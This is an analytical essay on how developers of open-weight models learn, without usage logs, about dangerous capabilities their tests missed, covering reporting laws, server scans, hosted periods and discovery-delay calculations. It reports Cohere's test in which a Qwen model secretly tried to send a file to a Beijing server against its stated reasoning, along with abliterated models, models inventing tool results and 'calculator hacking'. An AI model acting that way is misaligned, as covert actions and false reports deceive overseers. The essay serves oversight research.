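The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and publishing the weights does not exempt them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Once signatories learn that their model was involved in an incident, they must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

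The Code asks developers to look for incidents, considering sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. Developers can do all of this without usage logs. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them.

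Incident databases are a limited source, though, because they mostly collect already published reports. The AI Incident Database's report on LameHug, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), is CERT-UA's own advisory, so a developer reading it would learn of the attack only after CERT-UA had identified the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident fit open weights badly. For example, it covers injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights, but anyone may download weights that the developer has published. It also covers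 harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack on several thousand routers would probably fall well short of those thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. The shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer never learns of the incident. California's law partly addresses this problem by requiring a channel for the public to report incidents directly to the state.

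Many open-weight models are also trained with too little compute for these laws to apply. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model belongs to its most regulated class above 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Alibaba's published figures for the Qwen model used in LameHug give about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold and less than a twentieth of California's. Even a developer that knew of the attack immediately would probably have had no duty to report it under either law.

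### How much voluntary reporting misses

A developer that cannot observe how its model is used depends on other people choosing to report incidents. Medicine has long had a similar system, in which doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report the reaction to a regulator. Researchers have measured how often doctors do so by searching more thoroughly for reactions and counting how many had been reported.

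*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so in a typical study about six in every hundred reactions reached the regulator. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median under-reporting rate for serious reactions was lower in some of the general-practice studies, at 80%, but it remained at 95% in several hospital studies.

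Reporting of AI incidents could be even less complete. A doctor usually knows which drugs the patient has taken, has an established place to send a report, and treats patients who want the cause found. The victim of the router attack doesn't know a model was involved, and the attacker is trying to hide it.

In other ways, AI incidents are easier to learn from than the side effects of drugs. Security companies gain customers and attention by publishing unusual attacks, as the coverage of PromptLock shows, while doctors gain little from reporting a side effect. Regulators often need many reports to separate a drug's effects from a patient's illness, but one well-documented exploit could be enough to reveal a missed capability.

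The 94% figure comes from researchers who could examine patients and their records to find reactions that doctors had not reported. Nobody can check private copies of a model in the same way, so the figure cannot be applied to AI incidents, and the share of them that goes unreported is unknown.

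## Partial substitutes for usage logs

Reports of harm may take a long time to reach a developer. In the meantime, Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, public derivatives and warnings shared between companies. They concede that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap", though they can reveal whole classes of misuse.

It would help to know how many copies of an open-weight model exist, who runs them, what tasks they are used for, and how well they perform those tasks. Only the tasks and the results can reveal a missed capability, because somebody has to see the model write an exploit, for example, and learn that it works. The number of copies and who runs them matter more afterwards, when people decide how urgent the problem is and whom to warn.

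### Downloads and public copies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote their review. This figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of copies in use. Automated systems can download a model each time they start, so one company might account for thousands of downloads, and plenty of people download a model and never run it. But another company might download the file once and copy it to a hundred machines.

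In October 2026, CBS News found 8,000 or more models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed. This count is weak evidence of misuse because each search result is a file that somebody uploaded, and the number of files is a poor guide to how often people use them. A hobbyist can add a dozen files by uploading one model in different compressed sizes, while thousands of people can use a single upload without adding to the count. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it", meaning a copy that no longer refuses requests. If he is right, a developer that finds such a copy of its own model learns almost nothing about whether that model is more dangerous than others.

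A derivative model's name or description sometimes states its purpose, which a download count never does. Ancestry inference can also link an unlabelled derivative to its parent. Neither shows how well the derivative performs its task, so someone still has to test it.

### Hosts and model-routing services

Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers have the closest thing to the logs the developer gave up. Some customers reach these hosts through a model-routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many models. If the service keeps records, it can see when the same customer gives the same task to several models, which a developer hosting only its own models cannot. If a customer asks five models for an exploit for an office router, then sends every later request to just one of them, the customer has probably found that this model works best. The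 service could notice that preference without testing any exploits.

No hosting or routing company appears to have reported finding a missed capability in this way. One obstacle is that many customers choose open-weight models for privacy and may object to anyone reading their requests. A host also needs to know which successes would be surprising. A developer could help by publishing the tasks its model failed before release, although the list might give attackers ideas.

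### 175,000 exposed servers

In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on an attempt to count the copies of models that people run themselves. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines. They looked for servers running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

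SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, collected over 293 days of scanning. An open server can disclose its models and some settings to anyone who queries it. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. About 48% of hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety limits, and the true number is probably higher because the scan captured only the instructions that servers disclosed.

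The total is a poor estimate of how many copies people use. About 13% of the hosts, roughly 23,000, produced nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% appeared only once. Home internet connections often change address, so the scan may have counted some machines more than once. It also missed every server that kept Ollama's default setting, so the criminal with the router exploit would stay hidden by leaving that setting unchanged.

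The scan was not much better at showing who ran the servers. More than half were on fixed telecoms networks, which include home broadband, and SentinelLABS could not classify the network type for up to 19%. Even knowing the owner would not identify who was using the model, because anyone who finds an open server can send it requests. An attacker can use a stranger's machine for free, and the only record may be on a computer whose owner does not know it is publicly accessible.

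But the scan can help outsiders decide what to test. The most common models on these servers had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models that get most of the outside testing. The same three model families ranked highest no matter how SentinelLABS weighted its data, so testing a few small models would cover much of what these servers run.

### Cohere's test of a Qwen model

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log everything the model does. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published an example from its own testing in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model examined the machine it was running on and tried to send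 a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, although its written reasoning indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

The case concerns the model's behaviour more than its capability. Sending a file takes a single command that any competent coding model can write, and nobody had claimed that Qwen couldn't do it. The evidence also came from a security test, not from logs of everyday work, so it shows what a deployer could find by looking carefully.

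Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express's *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought it was more likely left over from training. If Alibaba's practice environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model would have learned to do the same by default. Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up experiment, in which Cohere typed the start of a network command and let the model fill in the address. This pushes the model towards naming a server and doesn't measure how often it would contact one unprompted.

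Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the finding. But when developers asked for more evidence, it uploaded the raw records of its tests for others to check. A company testing its own copy of a model has no customers' conversations to protect, so it can share its evidence more easily than Anthropic can share its misuse cases.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and, according to CNA, estimated that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million weekly actions. If 1,000 companies each ran the model for 10,000 actions a week instead, the totals would be the same, but each company's chance of seeing even one attempt would be at most 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. Up to about 95 companies would notice something odd, nearly always once, and each could easily dismiss it as a glitch. A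 single host would have all the attempts in one set of logs, where the pattern would be much harder to dismiss.

Deployers therefore lose something by working separately, even if they all keep perfect records. Most also use their models for ordinary business and will rarely ask for anything that would expose a dangerous capability. The criminal with the router exploit is also a deployer, and may have excellent logs but is unlikely to share them.

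### Two weeks on the developer's servers

A developer can collect its own usage logs by hosting a model before publishing the weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring their uses and effects at each stage. Z.AI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. Its security partners got access first, so ordinary users presumably had less than two weeks with the hosted model before anyone could download it.

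A hosted period is best suited to finding elicitation misses. If thousands of people try the router model with their own tools, somebody may connect a debugger within days, and the developer can see the result in time to reconsider the release. A later-method miss would stay hidden because the method doesn't exist yet. Most capabilities that require further training would also stay hidden, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune the hosted model.

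Casper and colleagues discuss offering fine-tuning as one of the stages. They argue that malicious users would have little reason to disguise their training data, because the developer would want to watch realistic misuse and so wouldn't block it. That seems optimistic, since users who don't expect to be blocked may still fear being recorded, banned or reported to the police.

Z.AI had announced its two-week delay, so a patient attacker who feared being logged would have lost little by waiting for a copy that nobody could monitor. The logs from a hosted period will therefore mostly cover people who have nothing to hide, are in a hurry or are careless. The makers of LameHug, for example, were careless enough to send their requests to a hosted Qwen model when they could have downloaded the weights. A developer may catch such attackers, but it can't treat two weeks without signs of misuse as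 evidence that its model is safe.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI's smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, first appeared on OpenRouter and other platforms without its maker's name. It quickly became popular as "Ox Alpha", and Z.AI later confirmed that the model was its own and published the weights. Users who didn't know that the weights would be published may have had less reason to wait for them, and if Z.AI ran the servers, it could have seen what those users did. However, a cautious criminal would be unlikely to send an anonymous company a request for an exploit.

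Two weeks is also a short time for reading logs. OpenAI needed about eight weeks to find its agent's Medicare breach in its own records. If a developer took that long to notice a revealing exchange from the first day of a two-week hosted period, the weights would already have been public for about six weeks. Other recent hosted periods were no longer than two weeks. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the hosted version. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* reports that Alibaba previewed that model in only a few of its own products from 19 July, then opened it to developers worldwide and announced the weights for the following week.

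A developer could see more of how its model is used by publishing only part of it and keeping the remaining layers on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without contacting them. Casper and colleagues write that these split deployments are slower, because the user's machine and the server must communicate repeatedly while the model generates text, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Some research on split deployment also aims to hide users' inputs from the developer, in which case the developer would know that somebody was using the model but not for what.

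### Closed models as advance warning

Closed models have usually reached new capabilities first, so people might use their tests and logs to predict what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If a closed model starts writing router exploits in March, router manufacturers can prepare for an open-weight model that does the same later in the year. The open-weight model's developer can also add the task to its tests, which might keep it from missing the capability.

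UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates how much time this leaves. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest typically require more than ten years of security experience. UK AISI then compared each open-weight model's release date with those of closed models that had a similar success rate.

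GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. From these results, UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

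The estimated gap could be too short or too long. On the corporate network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro's gap there was longer than seven months. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real gap could be shorter. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget can afford more attempts with them than an equal comparison allows.

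UK AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3, whose weights became public four to five months after that jump, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's two tests of exploit writing. On those tests, the gap stayed near the short end of UK AISI's range.

None of this applies beyond hacking, as UK AISI acknowledges. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months in general capability, but general rankings are a poor guide to any one dangerous capability. The gap in biology could be much longer or shorter.

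Even in hacking, the warning time is shorter than the gap between closed and open-weight models, because someone must first discover the capability in the closed model. If discovery and disclosure took twelve weeks, as they did with the Medicare breach, a four-month gap would leave router manufacturers about one month to prepare. There may also be no warning. Brent and McKelvey, for example, reported at the same time that Llama 3.1 and two closed models gave the same laboratory guidance.

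An open-weight model can also lead on one task while trailing overall. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten break-in scenarios based on flaws his team had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The details of the flaws were private, so the models could not have memorised them. Z.AI's GLM 5.1, released a few weeks earlier, beat Opus 4.6 across the ten scenarios overall. A small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Small Qwen models of the previous generation could not complete the evaluation.

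Ten scenarios are few, and Lebovic found that two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1. On UK AISI's broader set of tasks, GLM 5.1's successor only matched Opus 4.6. Both results can be right, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on average over 70 tasks and still be stronger on a handful of them. GLM-5.3's results also varied by task. Axios reports that, by Z.AI's own figures, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at writing exploits. Someone who relied on closed models for warning could have been late to notice the skill at which the open-weight model was ahead.

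A warning about a class of capability also doesn't identify which models have it. In mid-2026 everyone in the field knew that AI models could write exploits, but the router model's testers could still have concluded that theirs was an exception. News about a closed model might have made them try harder, but somebody would still have had to connect the debugging tool to find the capability.

### What each substitute can show

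| Substitute | How many copies | Who runs them | For what task | With what success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Popularity only | No | No | No |
| Public derivatives | Uploaded versions only | Uploader, not users | Sometimes, from the description | Only if someone tests them |
| Logs of hosts and routing services | Their own service only | Their customers | Yes, if they keep the requests | Partly, from replies and later requests |
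| Internet scans | Exposed servers only | Often just the network | No, only the settings | No |
| Deployers' logs | Their own copies | Their own users | Yes | Often, if the model acts as an agent |
| Hosted period before release | None exist yet | Early customers | Yes, for those who don't wait | Partly, as with any hosted model |
| Earlier closed models | No | No | Likely kinds of task | Only for the closed model |

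## How long discovery takes and which corrections wait for it

None of these substitutes shows a developer how someone is using a private copy. Nobody has measured how long each route to discovery takes, but a short calculation can show how much outside research would have to improve to make up for the lost logs.

### Four dates

Suppose the developer publishes the router model's weights on 1 March. By 1 July a security company has collected working exploits for a dozen brands of router, some of which contain fragments of a language model's replies. It concludes that attackers are using AI to write the exploits and warns the manufacturers, who release patches in August. In September police seize the criminal's computer, find the weights and tell the developer. The developer changes its next model in December.

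The model was released in March. The problem was discovered in July and traced to the model in September. The manufacturers made their correction in August because they could act without knowing which model was responsible. The developer had to wait until the model was identified, and its correction came in December.

When an outside tester or a log analyst finds the capability, discovery and attribution happen together, because that person already knows which model produced the exploit. When discovery starts with an incident, attribution usually isn't immediate and may never happen. Corrections can also be delayed until a message arrives, as they were for four weeks after OpenAI found its agent's Medicare breach.

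A long discovery delay doesn't always mean that testers were slow. The delay runs from the release of the weights, so for a later-method miss it includes the months before anyone had the method that exposes the capability.

### A calculation with invented rates

Suppose a missed capability can be discovered through usage logs, outside research or incidents, each at a constant rate. A rate of 0.5 per month means about a 1.7% chance of discovery on any given day and a 39% chance over a whole month.

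If the routes work independently, the chance that none has found the capability after *t* months is e^(−*Rt*), where *R* is the sum of their rates, and the mean delay is 1/*R*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same mathematics to how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The rates in the table are invented for illustration.

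| Case | Logs | Research | Incidents | Sum | Mean delay | Still undiscovered after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.5 months | 2% |
| Open-weight model, research doubled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4 months | 22% |
| Open-weight model, research six times as fast | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.5 months | 2% |
| Hosted model with weak logs | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 months | 30% |
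| Open-weight model with strong research | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.2 months | 7% |

In the first case, logs lead to about three-quarters of the discoveries. In the second case, publishing the weights doubles the rate of outside research but removes the logs, and the mean delay rises from 1.5 months to 4. The rate of outside research would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per month to make up for the lost logs. The chance that a capability stays hidden for six months rises proportionally more than the mean delay, from 2% to 22%.

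The developer may keep some logs by selling hosted access alongside the public weights. If those logs had a tenth of their original value, they would add 0.05 to the second case and reduce the mean delay to 3.3 months.

In the last two cases, openness shortens the delay from 5 months to 2.2 months. A host's logs might be that weak if the relevant customers had arranged for it to keep no data, or if the decisive result came from a laboratory. Outside research might quadruple if the model was popular and security companies competed to test it. If the incident rate stays the same, open weights speed discovery whenever they raise the rate of discovery through research by more than they lower the rate of discovery through logs.

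The evidence doesn't settle which pair of cases is more realistic. The 22 days CAISI took with GLM-5.2 would fit a high research rate, although people already suspected that skill. The almost eleven months before Brent and McKelvey's study of Llama 3.1 would fit a low rate. OpenAI took eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, close to the two-month mean that logs alone would give at a rate of 0.5, but this is one case, and the average can't include breaches that nobody ever finds in the logs.

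### Where the assumptions fail

The routes are not really independent. Commey acknowledges that this kind of calculation assumes there are no common shocks, meaning events that affect several routes at once. The attack on Hugging Face was one, because it led OpenAI to search its old records. An incident can also prompt outside testers to re-examine a model they had finished with, so discovery comes sooner than the calculation predicts. A shared blind spot makes discovery come later than predicted. If nobody thinks of routers, testers won't try them and log analysts won't search for them, so using both routes adds little.

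The calculation also assumes that all missed capabilities are equally easy to find. Suppose half of them have a combined rate of 0.45 and the other half, perhaps biological skills that few people can test, have a rate of 0.05. The average rate is still 0.25, as in the second case, but the mean delay is about 11 months instead of 4, because it is 2.2 months for the first half and 20 for the second. A developer that estimated its discovery rate from the capabilities people had already found would be too optimistic, because those are mostly the easy ones to find.

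Rates also change. Better elicitation can raise the research rate suddenly, as when someone publishes a cheap training recipe that works on old weights. But testers also move on to newer models, and the freedom to retest old weights shortens the delay only if people keep retesting them. If research in the second case fell from 0.2 to 0.02 after three months, the mean delay would rise from 4 months to almost 9.

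### How many harmful uses come before a report

The length of a delay is a poor measure of harm unless one also knows how often people misuse the model. Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that victims notice half of all harmful uses, that investigators link 40% of those to AI, and that they trace and report a quarter of the ones they link. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, so investigators trace and report one harmful use in 20.

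If each harmful use independently has a 5% chance of being reported, the first report comes at the 20th use on average (1/0.05). The number varies widely, with about an even chance that the report comes within the first 14 uses and a 10% chance that 45 pass without one (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10).

Improving the weakest step helps most. If victims noticed every harmful use, the expected count would fall from 20 to 10. If investigators instead traced and reported every case they had linked to AI, it would fall to 5. Private copies without an identifying mark might reduce the chance of tracing from 25% to 5%, which would raise the expected count to 100.

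The incident rate of 0.05 per month in the delay calculation corresponds to one harmful use a month with these odds. In the second case, where outside research also continues, discovery takes an average of 4 months, with about 4 harmful uses in that time. With ten harmful uses a month, the incident rate would rise to 0.5 and the mean delay would fall to 1.4 months, but about 14 harmful uses would happen before discovery. More frequent misuse therefore does more damage even though it is discovered sooner. Investigations also take time, and harmful uses continue while police trace the first one.

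Capable offenders are harder to trace than average offenders. This matters less when anyone can use the capability, because careless people will sooner or later reveal it. But if getting a working exploit out of the model takes expertise, nearly everyone who succeeds may also know how to hide, and the chance of a traced report could be close to zero.

The count is also of little use for the gravest dangers. The first harmful use of a model to engineer a virus could cause a pandemic, so it would make no sense to rely on incidents to discover that capability. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release and misuse. Society can absorb some harm from router exploits and learn from it, but the ability to engineer a virus has to be discovered through tests or people's requests before anyone succeeds.

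### What each correction needs

People can't recall an open-weight model, but they can still do a good deal after discovering a dangerous capability that was missed. Different corrections depend on different people knowing different things.

| Correction | Who acts | What they must know first | Must they know which model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and protect likely targets | Manufacturers, security agencies, network owners | What kind of attack to expect, and preferably which flaw | No |
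| Remove copies from hosting sites | Platforms and hosting companies | Which uploads contain the model or derive from it | Yes |
| Change the next model | Developer | What its model can do and how people bring it out | Yes |
| Withhold successors | Developer or a government | That the successor shares the capability or improves it | Usually |
| Retest relatives | Developers and outside testers | Which method exposed the capability and which models share a base | Yes, to find the relatives |

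**Warning and protecting targets.** This correction can start earliest because it doesn't wait for attribution. But a patch protects a router only once it is installed, and Commey likewise counts protection as starting on the day defenders finish deploying it. If manufacturers need a month to write the patch and owners take another three to install it, those four months are added to the discovery delay.

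Defenders may also have a backlog of other flaws. In October 2026 companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. Those same people would have had to find time for a warning about routers.

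Lambert is sceptical that open weights at this level lead to disaster. A few weeks earlier he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. By the end of October he still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

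He also points out that an exploit is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of a Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to put such a page online and get people to open it. These steps give defenders some time after discovery, but they lose that time if the discovery comes late.

**Removing copies.** A platform has to know which files to remove, so it must wait for attribution and then for someone to identify the derivatives. Suppose ten public derivatives exist a month after release and the number doubles every month. The platform would have 20 to find after two months and 320 after six. Some will have new names, and Casper and colleagues note that copies often go through several rounds of modification in different countries.

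Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run. If platforms remove that upload early, people who couldn't have made it themselves lose an easy source, but the professional team still has its copy.

How easily a model can be withdrawn also depends on the hardware it needs. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* puts the minimum requirement for that model at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop, so many people would depend on a hosting company that could withdraw it. A small model that runs on a laptop would be much harder to withdraw.

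No platform appears to have removed a leading open-weight model because of a missed capability, so it is unclear how quickly one would act. Changing the licence would be a poor substitute for removal. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model often fail to carry over to its derivatives.

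**Changing the next model** requires the developer to learn about the capability before it finishes that model, and successors arrive quickly. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June and, according to KIberblick, GLM-5.3's on 28 August, 73 days later. At the invented rates, a capability missed in the first release would have a 21% chance of still being undiscovered by then for the hosted model, and a 55% chance for the open-weight model with doubled research. The developer would also need time to retrain.

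Some corrections, such as removing hazardous knowledge at the source, have to wait longer because they require a new base model. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so it could change the later training but not what the base had already learned. If a dangerous capability is discovered just after a developer has trained a base, several successors may inherit it before the developer trains another. In the meantime, the developer can train the successors to refuse hazardous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training.

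**Withholding successors.** A developer can delay the release of a successor model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3's weights, and can do so on suspicion alone. The delay no longer helps once the successor is public, and it helps less before then if people can add the successor's dangerous capability to the weights they already have.

Rival models further limit what withholding a model can achieve. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Commey argues that withholding delays only people who lack another way to get a comparable capability. Commey's baseline uses illustrative rates, under which sophisticated attackers find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders in 1.43, so withholding would delay defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. Commey stresses that this alone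 doesn't justify release, since withholding also keeps the capability from opportunists who have no substitute.

**Retesting related models.** Once someone has found the router capability with a debugging tool, testing other models from the same base with that tool takes little effort. The tester needs to know the method and which models share that base, but not who misused the first model.

Delay is harmful because many products can depend on one base model. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few widely used base models can cause failures across all the applications built on them. They advise developers to retest when they change a model's training, architecture, tools or release mode. Discovery of a dangerous capability in a related model would be a sensible addition to that list, because it can show that an earlier test was too weak even though the tested model has not changed.

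Closed models can also be relatives of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues write that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A developer that sells a hosted model similar to its open-weight release therefore has a reason to retest both.

### Protection that does not wait for discovery

Several measures work even if nobody discovers that testers missed a dangerous capability. Before release, a developer can do worst-case training, as Wallace and colleagues did on gpt-oss, or remove hazardous material from the training data. Filtering the data is appealing for open-weight models because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

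Filtering seems to work best when a developer can leave out most of a scientific field, as with some areas of biology. It is less promising for hacking, where the same knowledge helps people attack and defend systems. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool. They also mention attempts to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model, so that the developer could leave those parts out of the public release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

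Other measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. Router manufacturers can turn on automatic updates and turn off remote administration by default. Someone has to anticipate the general danger to take these measures, but doesn't need to know that a particular developer's tests were wrong. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so defenders can use closed models to get a rough idea of what to prepare for.

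A developer can also give defenders early access before it publishes the weights. Commey treats this as a race in which defenders have to finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ and the head start lasts τ months, the chance that a given defender finishes in time is

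μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose a defender takes three months on average to find, fix and patch its flaws, while an attacker takes a year to find a substitute. The defender has a 15% chance of finishing in time with a two-week head start, about as long as Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights, and a 57% chance with a three-month head start.

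## What evaluators cannot learn without usage data

A head start can protect defenders even if nobody learns that the developer's tests missed a capability. But the developer will probably use the same tests on its next model, and they may miss the same capability again. Premise 4 of the argument about late correction includes the claim that evaluators learn from discovering missed capabilities. How much they learn depends on what they find out besides the capability itself.

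### What one exploit can teach a tester

Suppose the router model's developer hears that somebody used the model to write a working exploit, although the model failed all forty tasks in the developer's own tests. One possible explanation is that 100,000 people tried with the same simple setup as the testers and one succeeded. Forty tasks could hardly have revealed such a rare success, so the developer would need far more trials. Another possibility is that users with debugging tools succeed on one task in five. At that rate, only about one in 7,500 forty-task tests would have no successes, so the testers must have worked under worse conditions, and the developer should give them better tools. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the exploit alone, but could with a log of the attempts.

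Evaluators also need to know a test's false-negative rate, which is the share of a model's real capabilities that testers judge absent. Suppose testers try 100 dangerous tasks, and later use shows that the model can do 50 of them. If the testers had found 40 of those 50, the false-negative rate is 20%. The other 50 tasks are harder to classify, because a lack of successes is evidence that the model can't do a task only if users tried it. If thousands of users tried a task and failed, the model probably can't do it.

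If an open-weight model has ten dangerous capabilities that testing missed, and each has a 5% chance of being reported to the developer, there is a 60% chance that the developer hears of none and concludes that its tests missed nothing. If it receives one report, it can't tell whether that was the only miss or one of ten. A company hosting the model would also undercount, because some users hide their work and some results appear only offline, but it could at least count the attempts in its logs.

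### Forecasts that OpenAI checked against real use

OpenAI used logs of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The researchers took conversations that users had held with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out business customers and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI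 to use their data for improving its models.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

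Across three releases, the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation's forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The forecasts did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better.

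The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, while changes in what users asked for mattered less. Without the real conversations, they would have had no reason to doubt the forecast of 1.7.

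The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4 was released, so the forecasts for that model were not made entirely in advance. However, they finalized the new forecasts before looking at the results.

Real conversations also reduce the problem of models behaving differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the traditional tests in every group.

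All 20 categories concern what a model tends to do, however, and none measures a dangerous capability. A grader can see that a reply helps with a violent crime without knowing whether the advice would work. To forecast exploit writing this way, OpenAI would have to run the exploits. Sampling can also miss rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The study shows that logs let a developer measure and correct its forecasts, but it doesn't show that any developer has yet done this for the capabilities it fears most.

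### Six months without bad news

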